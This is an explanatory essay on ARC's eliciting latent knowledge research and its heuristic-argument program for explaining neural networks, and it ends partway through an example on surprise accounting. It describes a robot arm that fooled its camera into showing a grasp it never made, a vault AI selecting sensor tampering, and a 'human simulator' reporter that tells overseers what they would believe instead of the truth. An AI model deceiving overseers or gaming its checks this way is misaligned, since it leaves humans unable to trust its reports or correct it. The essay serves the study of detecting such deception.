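# Heuristic Explanations of Neural Networks as a Route to Latent Knowledge

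## Latent knowledge and the tampered-sensor problem

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the report. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not reveal in its outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches ways to train AI systems to be helpful and honest, posed the problem in this form in December 2021. During 2022 it settled on trying to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, to a standard weaker than mathematical proof, and then checking whether the explanation covers a new case. This is still ARC's aim. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organization's returning executive director says his main focus is finding such explanations and using them against misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues something other than what its developers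 intended.

A small version of this problem has already occurred. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) describes an OpenAI experiment in which developers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. Instead, the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle could have exposed the trick. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, has some sympathy for the view that better oversight of this kind will be enough, but he thinks this is far from guaranteed because a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit any remaining loopholes.

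### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a function built out of many simple arithmetic steps. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and they stay fixed once training is over. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the weights and an input to produce an output, so they differ from input to input. The input distribution is the probability of each possible input. If f(x) is the output on an input x, the expected output E[f] is the average of f(x) over that distribution. For example, if f(x) is 1 when a model predicts that a certain diamond will stay in view and 0 when it does not, then E[f] is the share of situations in which the model makes that prediction.

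Training sets a network's weights. Developers choose a training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples, and gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if their internal calculations and their outputs on other inputs are very different.

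### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduce the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the SmartVault, an imaginary building designed to protect a diamond. The building has a camera and a huge number of actuators, which its owners do not know how to operate well, so they have an AI system do it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences. Humans, or a model trained to predict their ratings, rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video is rated highest.

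Some of those sequences stop thieves, while others let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, leaving the images just as they would be if the diamond were safe. Selecting for good-looking video does not favor the sequences that stop thieves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supports adding sensors but argues against depending on them, because they may fail against a sufficiently complex plan and because owners who must keep adding cameras to protect a diamond from their own security system are in an unstable position.

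The predictor, however, has to register the tampering somehow, because a network that computed nothing corresponding to it could not predict the images correctly after the camera stops showing the room. In this sense, the predictor "knows" that something is wrong. Christiano and colleagues rely on informal signs of knowledge rather than a formal definition. The main signs are that some feature of the network's computation robustly tracks the fact in question and that this lowers the network's loss. They also limit themselves to plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It would be enough for the owners to learn that the ordinary story, in which the diamond sat still and a working camera recorded it, is false. The model would not need to describe how the theft worked.

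### Two reporters with the same loss

An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an additional network component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. Training it requires questions with known answers, so humans label situations simple enough to judge confidently, including clumsy attempts at tampering that are obvious on the video. Researchers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also do so in cases no human can judge.

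The difficulty is that two very different reporters pass this training. Christiano and colleagues illustrate them by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". An honest reporter, which they call the "direct translator", finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and gives the corresponding human answer. A human simulator ignores the positions and works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would conclude, then gives that conclusion.

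Their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" compare as follows.

| Situation | Can humans label it reliably? | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft with clumsy, visible tampering | Yes | No | No |
| Theft with tampering that leaves the images unchanged | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which is missing from the training data, so their losses are equal. Adding more labels of the same kind does not break the tie, because every label is a human judgment about a video, which is what the human simulator computes. If the labelers ever make a confident mistake, training favors the simulator, which reproduces the mistake, over the honest reporter, which is penalized for answering correctly. The paper mostly sets labeling errors aside, on the grounds that there are several promising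 ways to reduce or tolerate them, whereas the tie would remain even with perfect labels.

None of this shows that training would produce the simulator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already figured out what is going on. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for lay readers, leaves the outcome to inscrutable reasons or a coin flip, which seems about right given the argument. That is a poor basis for trusting the reporter, because if training does produce the simulator, its answers give the vault's search procedure no reason to avoid tampering that would deceive a person.

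Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. But they think it would be strange for a method to work on messy networks and fail on a model as simple as a Bayes net. If anything, they expect the messiness to make honesty harder to secure.

### Strategies and counterexamples

The Bayes net comes from a research method that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which the strategy could yield a dishonest reporter. If the description holds up, the builder must start again. The breaker's case has to be possible, but it need not be likely. The paper uses this strict standard because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might stop working soon after the systems improve, leaving little time to replace it. The Alignment Research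 Center acknowledges in a statement of its methodology that working on paper lets it consider many ideas quickly, but that it may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. So a strategy that loses this game might still work on the networks that companies train.

Every strategy that the report examines in detail fails in the worst case, though some fail more clearly than others. One group tries to obtain better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results from inside knowledge. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within human concepts would still match those labels, but would miss tampering that exploits a fact about transistors unknown to any human. AI assistants could extend human understanding, but gradient descent may pick up some knowledge far more efficiently than any process resembling science. Another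 group of strategies adds a penalty to the loss, meant to fall harder on the simulator than on the honest reporter. A complexity penalty would count against the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the honest reporter's dictionary may grow with the predictor, so for a large enough predictor translation is more complex than simulation. Penalizing computation time runs into a similar problem, though the report suggests that a clever choice of training data might still rescue the idea. A third penalty targets reporters that draw on the late stages of the predictor's calculation, where the finished video appears. It fails if a robber first rigs the camera and then steals only if the theft will go unnoticed. The predictor can then work out what the human will believe before it works out whether the diamond is gone, so a dishonest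 reporter can stop early.

ARC opened the game to outsiders in early 2022. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving the worst case if it forced the breaker to find a new counterexample. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. One winning idea was to require continuity by penalizing abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a robber might raise a false picture in front of the camera faster in each of ten thefts, until on the tenth the picture goes up between two frames. The world hardly changes between the ninth theft and the tenth, so an honest reporter's answers hardly change, but the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would catch the simulator if small changes in the predictor's activations correspond to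 small changes in the world, but they may not. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change with large consequences.

The organizers wrote that they had already considered the approaches in most entries, which suggests that they had found many of the more obvious ideas. It does not show that the problem is insoluble. In the 2021 report, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

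### Looking for the normal reason

One of the strategies without a clear counterexample, which the report described only vaguely in an appendix, was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A human expects, for instance, that a diamond present one minute will usually be present the next. An honest reporter meets this expectation because the predictor's internal structure already contains the regularity, whereas a simulator may give the same answers because it searches for a story that a human would find consistent.

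By the end of 2022 ARC had shifted almost entirely to this approach, and had given it a simpler form that does not begin with a reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from trusted data, here a set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. On these inputs the model predicts that millions of pixels will form the image of a diamond, that different cameras will agree about it, and that it will stay the same over time. ARC wants to explain this pattern using only the finished weights and the input distribution, rather than by saying that training fitted the model to a world containing stable diamonds. The plan is to find this normal reason for the pattern on the trusted data and, when the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, to check whether the same reason applies.

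Suppose the predictor is in effect a detailed simulation of physics. The diamond looks the same from frame to frame because the cameras pick up light reflected from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way. With a hacked camera, the normal reason fails at a different point, because light from the vault no longer determines the picture. Even an atom-for-atom replica does not restore the normal reason. The atoms ordinarily stay in place because they are stable under small disturbances, but here careful engineering kept the arrangement the same through a huge disturbance. ARC even suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, whatever the robber did might as well count as not stealing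 it.

With this approach, humans no longer need to label cases they cannot judge. Instead, they need a set of cases in which they are confident that nothing untoward happened. New cases are then compared with these inside the model, where there is some reason to expect a difference. Neyman gives the intuition that a system's activations should differ systematically between doing a task and deceiving the people who check it, even when those people observe the same thing. Turning this intuition into a detection procedure raises further problems.

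The more basic problem is that the plan depends on the idea of a "reason", which has no definition. Christiano and colleagues admitted in 2021 that they had no good answer to what reasons are, though they could describe extreme cases. The emptiest reason for a regularity is "just because", which means running the whole model on many inputs and observing that the regularity holds. A much better one might be available if a single neuron (one unit of the network) stood for "diamond present at ten minutes", another for "diamond present at eleven minutes", and a large weight connected the two. They also had several rough suggestions for cases in between, such as that a reason is a chain of local relationships that together account for a larger one, but were not sure that any of them was right. Mathematical proof would supply a precise standard, but according to the 2022 post, no one should be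 expected to prove, for a predictor as complex as a physical simulation, that its weights give rise to lasting objects. The post instead calls for explanations that are weaker than proofs but that an algorithm could still find and check, and says "We don't yet have an adequate notion of 'explanation'".

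## Heuristic arguments and heuristic estimators

ARC's candidate for the missing notion of explanation is the heuristic argument, a deductive argument for an estimate. It works forward from the definition of a quantity, as a proof does, but fills gaps with default assumptions that further arguments can overturn. ARC researcher Mark Xu told the podcast host Daniel Filan that what he calls a model's mechanism is closely related to a heuristic argument, and is roughly an argument that would make it obvious why the model behaves as it does. On this view, the normal reason a diamond stays on camera would be a heuristic argument about the predictor's weights.

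Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments informally, especially in number theory. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out the problem of making these arguments precise. The main ingredient is the presumption of independence, which they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating in essentially the same form in 2012. Someone who has estimates for the probabilities of two events A and B, but knows nothing about how they relate, estimates the probability of both as P(A) × P(B). For averages, the same default is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]. The presumption no longer applies once someone finds a connection between the two events or quantities.

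### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians expect there to be infinitely many such pairs, but nobody has proved it. To estimate how many pairs (x, x + 2) there are with x up to some limit N, Christiano and colleagues begin with the prime number theorem, which implies that a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same goes for x + 2. If the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8 and the estimate is 5,239.

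But the two events are not independent. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, whereas x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But x and x + 2 both avoid it only if x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate is multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Each odd prime p contributes a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which gets closer to 1 as p grows. The product of these factors over all odd primes is the twin prime constant C₂, about 0.660. The revised estimate is therefore 2C₂N/ln²N, roughly 30% above the original.

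For a million, the successive estimates are as follows.

| Considerations included so far | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Density of primes only | 5,239 |
| Parity | 10,478 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 7,859 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 7,368 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 7,163 |
| Divisibility by all other primes | 6,917 |
| Greater density of primes among smaller numbers | 8,248 |

The last row replaces the single density 1/ln N with the density 1/ln x at each x. This correction matters when N is a million, but its relative size becomes negligible as N grows. The actual number of pairs, counted directly, is 8,169, so the final estimate is off by about 1%.

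Such an estimate can be wrong by chance or because someone overlooked a connection. The method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be very surprising. For pairs of primes (x, x + 1), the first step would again give N/ln²N, and another use of the presumption of independence would give infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But this overlooks the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is (2, 3). The probabilities in a heuristic argument measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the risk of an overlooked connection, so even a probability of 1 is open to revision.

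Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, is a more serious example. If being an nth power and being a sum of two nth powers are independent, the probability of any solution for n = 4 is 2.8%. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and three further considerations move it to 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. For n = 3, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1, but there is no solution. The argument against this prediction starts with a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none.

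Christiano and colleagues consider this reversal unusual, and a conjecture of Euler's is a good example in their favor. In 1769 he proposed that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. Christiano and colleagues also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and, without a formal standard, could not check how easily they might have argued for false conclusions.

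### Proofs, samples and Bayesian posteriors

A heuristic argument is usually much easier to find than a proof because it only has to account for the connections people have noticed, while a proof has to rule out all others. Suppose 15 balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction. Describing the positions and velocities of all the balls takes 60 numbers. If the balls are independent, we only need to track the probabilities of the four numbers that describe a single ball, and after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half. Proving that estimates of this kind are correct for a large physical system would require showing that nothing as organized as life is likely to arise in it, since life would make them completely wrong. The difficulty of such a proof is a good reason not to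 wait for proofs about a predictor that models the physical world.

Sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method, estimates an average by trying random inputs. If a program outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence that it almost always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because there is no key consideration to overlook. They object that sampling does not show why the program outputs 1. It would give the same answer if the program's code were scrambled beyond recognition without changing its outputs.

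Deductive estimation and sampling use computed values differently. Suppose a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms has an estimated value of 0, and someone computes 1,000 of the terms and finds that each is 7. A deductive estimate rises by 7,000, because those terms are part of the sum. Sampling treats them as representative of the rest and raises the estimate to 7 × 2²⁵⁶. Picking the 1,000 terms with a fixed, random-looking formula instead of at random would not make sampling deductive, because it would reveal no more about why the terms are 7. The three authors call the first kind of reasoning deductive and the second inductive, but have no formal definition of either.

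A heuristic estimate is closer to a Bayesian posterior, the probability someone holds after updating on new evidence, because both are best guesses from limited knowledge. But Bayesian updating often reasons backward from an observation to its likely cause, whereas a heuristic argument reasons forward from a definition to its consequences. A careful Bayesian would also assign some probability to connections that nobody has found yet, which the estimate for (x, x + 1) did not do. Logical induction, a 2016 algorithm by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, is inductive because it gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. It could eventually give weight to arguments like the one about twin primes, but it would not identify a valid one the first time it encountered it.

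### From arguments to an estimator

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a proposed formal proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator, G, would be the counterpart for heuristic arguments. It would take a quantity Y and a set Π of arguments π₁, π₂ and so on, found separately and written in a formal language, and return a numerical estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). Unlike a proof, a single heuristic argument doesn't settle a question, so the estimator would have to be able to combine several. It would also have to return a default estimate when there are no arguments.

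*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sum of digits. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any digits are calculated, the estimator treats each as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. Then G(Y | π₁₀₁) should be 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Adding a proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 returns the estimate to 90. Given all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

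These arguments are easy to combine because each one concerns a different term. In most problems of interest, the arguments overlap.

### A reused input in a small circuit

Christiano and colleagues propose Boolean circuits as a test case. A Boolean circuit applies a sequence of logical operations, or gates, to inputs that are each 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the whole circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are fair coin flips.

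Mean propagation, the simplest method, goes through the gates in order and assumes the two inputs to each gate are independent. If the inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq, an OR gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and an XOR gate with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

One example circuit in the 2022 paper takes three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and outputs 1 for only two of their eight possible combinations, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The following gates compute this function.

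| Gate | Mean propagation | True probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| b = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| w = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c = a AND w | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| d = b AND w | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output = c XOR d | 30/64 | 2/8 |

Mean propagation is exact until the last gate, where it fails because c and d both depend on w. They therefore tend to be 1 together, and XOR outputs 0 when both are 1. The probability that the output is 1 is P(c) + P(d) − 2P(c and d) = 3/4 − 2P(c and d). Mean propagation estimates P(c and d) as 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64.

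To improve the estimate, an argument has to supply a better value for P(c and d). Since c and d share w, both are 1 exactly when a, b and w are all 1. If those three are independent, this has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 9/32, and the estimate for the output falls from 0.47 to 0.19, closer to the true value of 0.25. Another argument might use the fact that a and b share z₂, which makes them both 1 with probability 5/8 instead of 9/16. But if w is still presumed independent of the pair, the estimate drops to 0.125, which is further off. Accounting for the relationship among all three variables corrects the error. When w is 1, one of z₁ and z₃ is 0, so a and b can both be 1 only if z₂ is 1. The probability that a, b and w are all 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the output estimate becomes exactly 1/4.

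This last connection can't be seen in any pair of gates, since w is independent of both a and b taken separately. An estimator needs a sensible default for such cases, where the relationships between pairs of variables are known but the relationship among all three is not. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the largest difficulty in formalizing heuristic arguments. Two more elaborate methods, covariance propagation and cumulant propagation, track connections among pairs and larger groups of gates.

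### Conditions on a good estimator

Without a satisfactory estimator, the 2022 paper lists six conditions that one should meet. Two of them make G behave like an average. A number written out explicitly should get its own value, so that G(c | Π) = c, because there is nothing about it to be uncertain of. This covers "4" but not necessarily "2 × 2", which may need an argument that does the multiplication. The estimator should also be linear, so that for any fixed numbers a and b,

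G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).

Without linearity, the estimates for the parts of a quantity may not add up to the estimate for the whole. For example, suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more about them, the estimator gives 1/2 to each of the four cases "both are 1", "only A is 1", "only B is 1" and "neither is 1". Exactly one of these cases must hold, so the estimates should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.

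The third condition is respect for proofs. For any proof that X ≥ 0, there should be a corresponding argument π* such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π*. Heuristic arguments would then be at least as powerful as proofs, and no number of weaker arguments could override a proved result. Together with linearity, this condition implies that the estimator assigns two quantities the same estimate when given a proof that they are equal.

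Two more conditions are that an estimate should not change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when arguments are repeated or reordered, since none of this adds information about the quantity. The last condition is the presumption of independence. If Π contains no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π). This condition and the one about irrelevant arguments are informal, because nobody has precisely defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think".

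Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Cumulant propagation meets every condition except respect for proofs. Neyman's 2024 doctoral dissertation describes an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but the algorithm's estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument. These failures suggest that the conditions are hard to satisfy together, but do not show that doing so is impossible.

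The list allows a valid argument to make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing favors either value, so the estimate for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. In the twin prime example, the estimate was 310 below the true count after the correction for 3, and 1,252 below after the corrections for the remaining primes, all of which were valid.

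### Spurious and cherry-picked arguments

The main open problem in the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that accepts the good informal arguments without also accepting spurious ones. To state it, Christiano and colleagues collect examples in which a quantity X has a convincing informal argument for a value μ, and in which any large revision would astonish experts. In such cases an argument that moves the estimate far from μ is probably spurious. An estimator handles the example correctly if somebody can translate the informal argument into a formal one, π, such that

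G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π.

The word "every" makes this demanding, because Π may include arguments that an adversary chose in order to mislead. How close the estimate must stay to μ depends on the example. For twin primes up to N, the permitted revision must become negligible as N grows.

One could meet this requirement trivially by writing the expected answers into the estimator, so the authors propose testing candidates on examples their designers haven't seen. Existing methods already struggle with easier tests. A 1936 model by Harald Cramér treats the primes as a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. The actual density of twin primes is about 30% higher than the model's estimate, because the model omits the corrections for parity and small primes. One could try to fix this by letting an argument prove any property of the primes and then treat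 them as a random set with that property, but a freely chosen property can lead to any conclusion.

Individually sound arguments can mislead if someone selects them for their effect. In the earlier example of the sum of 20 digits, the first estimate was 90 and the true value is 78. Nine of the digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Someone who presents proofs of only those nine digits moves the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who presents proofs of only the other 11, which add up to 18, moves it to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. Every proof is correct, but both estimates are further from the true value than the first estimate was.

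In 2024 Christiano and colleagues raised the same difficulty with an argument that computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. They left open whether the estimator should detect the selection or return the sum of the positive terms. If it returns that sum, something else must identify the argument as poor, and they suggested penalizing arguments for the computations they contain. This would favor a short argument about the structure of a sum over a long list of its terms. The penalty would help in searching for good arguments, but an estimator given a cherry-picked argument would still give a misleading estimate.

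Cherry-picking matters for latent knowledge because an explanation of a neural network would come from a search, probably one run by an optimization algorithm. If the search rewards a particular estimate, it can select arguments that favor that estimate without anyone intending it.

### The case against maximum entropy

Statisticians often use the principle of maximum entropy to fill gaps in their knowledge. Among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, they choose the most spread out, which assumes the least beyond those facts. If they know only the separate probabilities of two events, this choice makes the events independent. The principle might therefore seem to be the general form of the presumption of independence.

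Maximum entropy can give a sensible estimate where cumulant propagation does not. Let X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance (average squared distance from the average) of 1. The covariance of two variables measures how far they vary together. Suppose it is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z, but has not been computed for X and Z. Cumulant propagation sets the cumulants it does not track, such as this missing covariance, to 0. It then estimates E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] as −1.2, which violates respect for proofs because a square is never negative. Maximum entropy instead sets the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of +0.42.

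Christiano and colleagues think 0.81 is quite likely the right answer here, but they did not adopt maximum entropy as a general principle. In some problems, a maximum entropy distribution does not exist. In their example, the known statistics of a variable X imply rare, very large values. Making those values rarer and more extreme brings the entropy ever closer to an upper limit it never reaches, while the average of X⁶ grows indefinitely. In other problems, the distribution exists but would take too long to compute. For example, if someone knows how each group of five out of six variables behaves together, maximum entropy determines a guess for the product of all six, but Christiano and colleagues do not know how to approximate such guesses in a reasonable amount of time. An estimator has to be an efficient program, so they want an alternative that is practical to compute and still meets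 the coherence conditions.

### Unpredictable errors

Some unnatural estimators satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, including the algorithm whose answers change in response to uninformative arguments. The 2024 paper looks for a further condition, starting from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which someone who can tell that new evidence will raise their estimate should raise it now.

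Christiano and colleagues express this in two formulas. The first is iterated estimation. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G(Y | Π) is the estimate from the larger set of arguments. The outer G estimates that number from the smaller set alone, and the result must equal the current estimate of Y. In the digit example, the estimate from no arguments is 90. The proof π₁₀₁ will change it to 90.5, but nothing known beforehand indicates whether it will rise or fall, so the best guess at the later estimate is also 90.

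The second formula, error orthogonality, applies the same idea to the estimate of any other quantity X. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both subsets of Π, then

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error that remains in the estimate of Y after accounting for all the arguments in Π. The second is an estimate of X based on some of those arguments. If their expected product were not zero, the estimate of X would help predict the error, and one could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X.

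The restriction to subsets is essential. Let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose that the two inner estimates use no arguments while the outer one uses π₁₀₁. The outer estimate of Y is then 90.5, the inner one is 90, and the inner estimate of X is 4.5, so the formula gives 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 instead of 0. This result is reasonable, because someone with more information can predict the errors of someone with less.

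Both conditions are hard to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A designer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognizes expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returns G(Y | Π′), even if the estimator is otherwise bad. The conditions also give little help in finding an estimator, because even the simplest equation that follows from them includes the estimator's own code, which nobody has written yet.

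### Accuracy and its barriers

To avoid this self-reference, Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the outer estimate with an ordinary average. They choose a probability distribution D over many similar problems Y, and a predictor X, which is some easily computed number that varies from problem to problem. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[ (Y − f(Y)) × X ] = 0,

where E averages over D. This is equivalent to saying that no multiple of X, added to f, would reduce the average squared error. When X is the constant 1, the condition says that the errors average out to zero. An estimator is self-accurate if the condition holds with X = f, in which case no rescaling of the estimator would improve it.

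For example, let each problem be the sum 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimator f = 3c₂ has an average error of 0 and is self-accurate. But its error is 2c₁, and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2, so it is not c₁-accurate. Adding 2c₁ to f would fix this. In general, linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several predictors, gives an estimator that is accurate with respect to all of them. The paper applied this method to two hard problems, and the results cast doubt on whether it is a principled way to combine arguments.

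One problem was to estimate the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. By a 1918 theorem, the answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is a product of covariances. There are three terms for four variables, but more than 650 million for 20. A natural heuristic argument computes part of this sum, which can be fast even for a huge number of terms if the part has the right structure. But combining two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many terms they share. The paper proves that counting the shared terms is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. It also conjectures that no efficient method of combining the arguments, linear or not, would be accurate.

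They then relaxed the requirement to approximate accuracy and found an algorithm that estimates the overlap by sampling. It is efficient if the arguments are different enough, but its running time can grow exponentially if two arguments cover almost the same terms. A modified form of regression would probably remove this problem, but they think the result might no longer be self-accurate. This barrier is less firm than the first, since they have not ruled out a better algorithm.

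The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To compute the permanent, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries together, and adds up the products for every such choice. For a grid with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), the permanent is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. The estimate depends on the presumption of independence. Choosing an entry from each row independently, without regard to columns, gives 9, as does doing the same by columns. Ignoring both rows and columns gives 10.125.

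Regression combines the three estimates accurately over grids of random numbers, but it gives a negative estimate for a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight zeros, even though a grid with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. A more natural way to combine the estimates is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the third estimate. For the two-by-two grid this gives 9 × 9 / 10.125, which is exactly 8, and it never gives a negative result for a grid without negative entries. But this estimator does not meet the definition of accuracy. The definition is probably at fault if it favors a combination that gives an absurd result over one with a good rationale.

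Christiano and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They also object that the choice of distribution D is arbitrary. This is perhaps the most important problem for their purposes, because an explanation of one network should not depend on which other networks are included in an average. They still believe that a good estimator would satisfy some version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but they had no version they found satisfactory.

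At the time of that paper, no known algorithm met the specification for a heuristic estimator. There was no general rule for combining overlapping arguments, no settled treatment of cherry-picked ones, and no formal line between deduction and induction. The authors thought it plausible that linearity, respect for proofs, and one more condition would be enough to determine a reasonable estimator. Meanwhile, they had become interested in a more concrete kind of explanation for neural networks, a statistical model of the network's activations that one might train to account for a particular behavior.

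## Measuring how much an explanation explains

To search for explanations automatically, an algorithm needs a way to score them. Jacob Hilton proposed one in 2024, called surprise accounting, in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The score is the improbability of the explanation itself, plus whatever improbability the behavior still has for someone who accepts the explanation:

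total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of times something in it "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or the number of free parameters, which are settings that someone could have chosen differently.

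A circuit's output on a given input follows logically from the circuit and the input, so it would not surprise anyone with unlimited computing power. A 2026 overview from ARC, which gives one researcher's view of the program, describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler might give a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even. The probabilities in surprise accounting make sense if we read them the same way.

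### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a Boolean circuit that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. In the top half, a tree of seven AND and OR gates reduces the eight inputs to a single value. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs and another seven gates, and a final gate combines the two values. Some of the wires also have a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE.

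With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip that happened to land on TRUE, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits. An exhaustive check leaves nothing uncertain, but it consists of 256 separate results that all happen to come out the same way, so its total is 256 + 0, also 256 bits.

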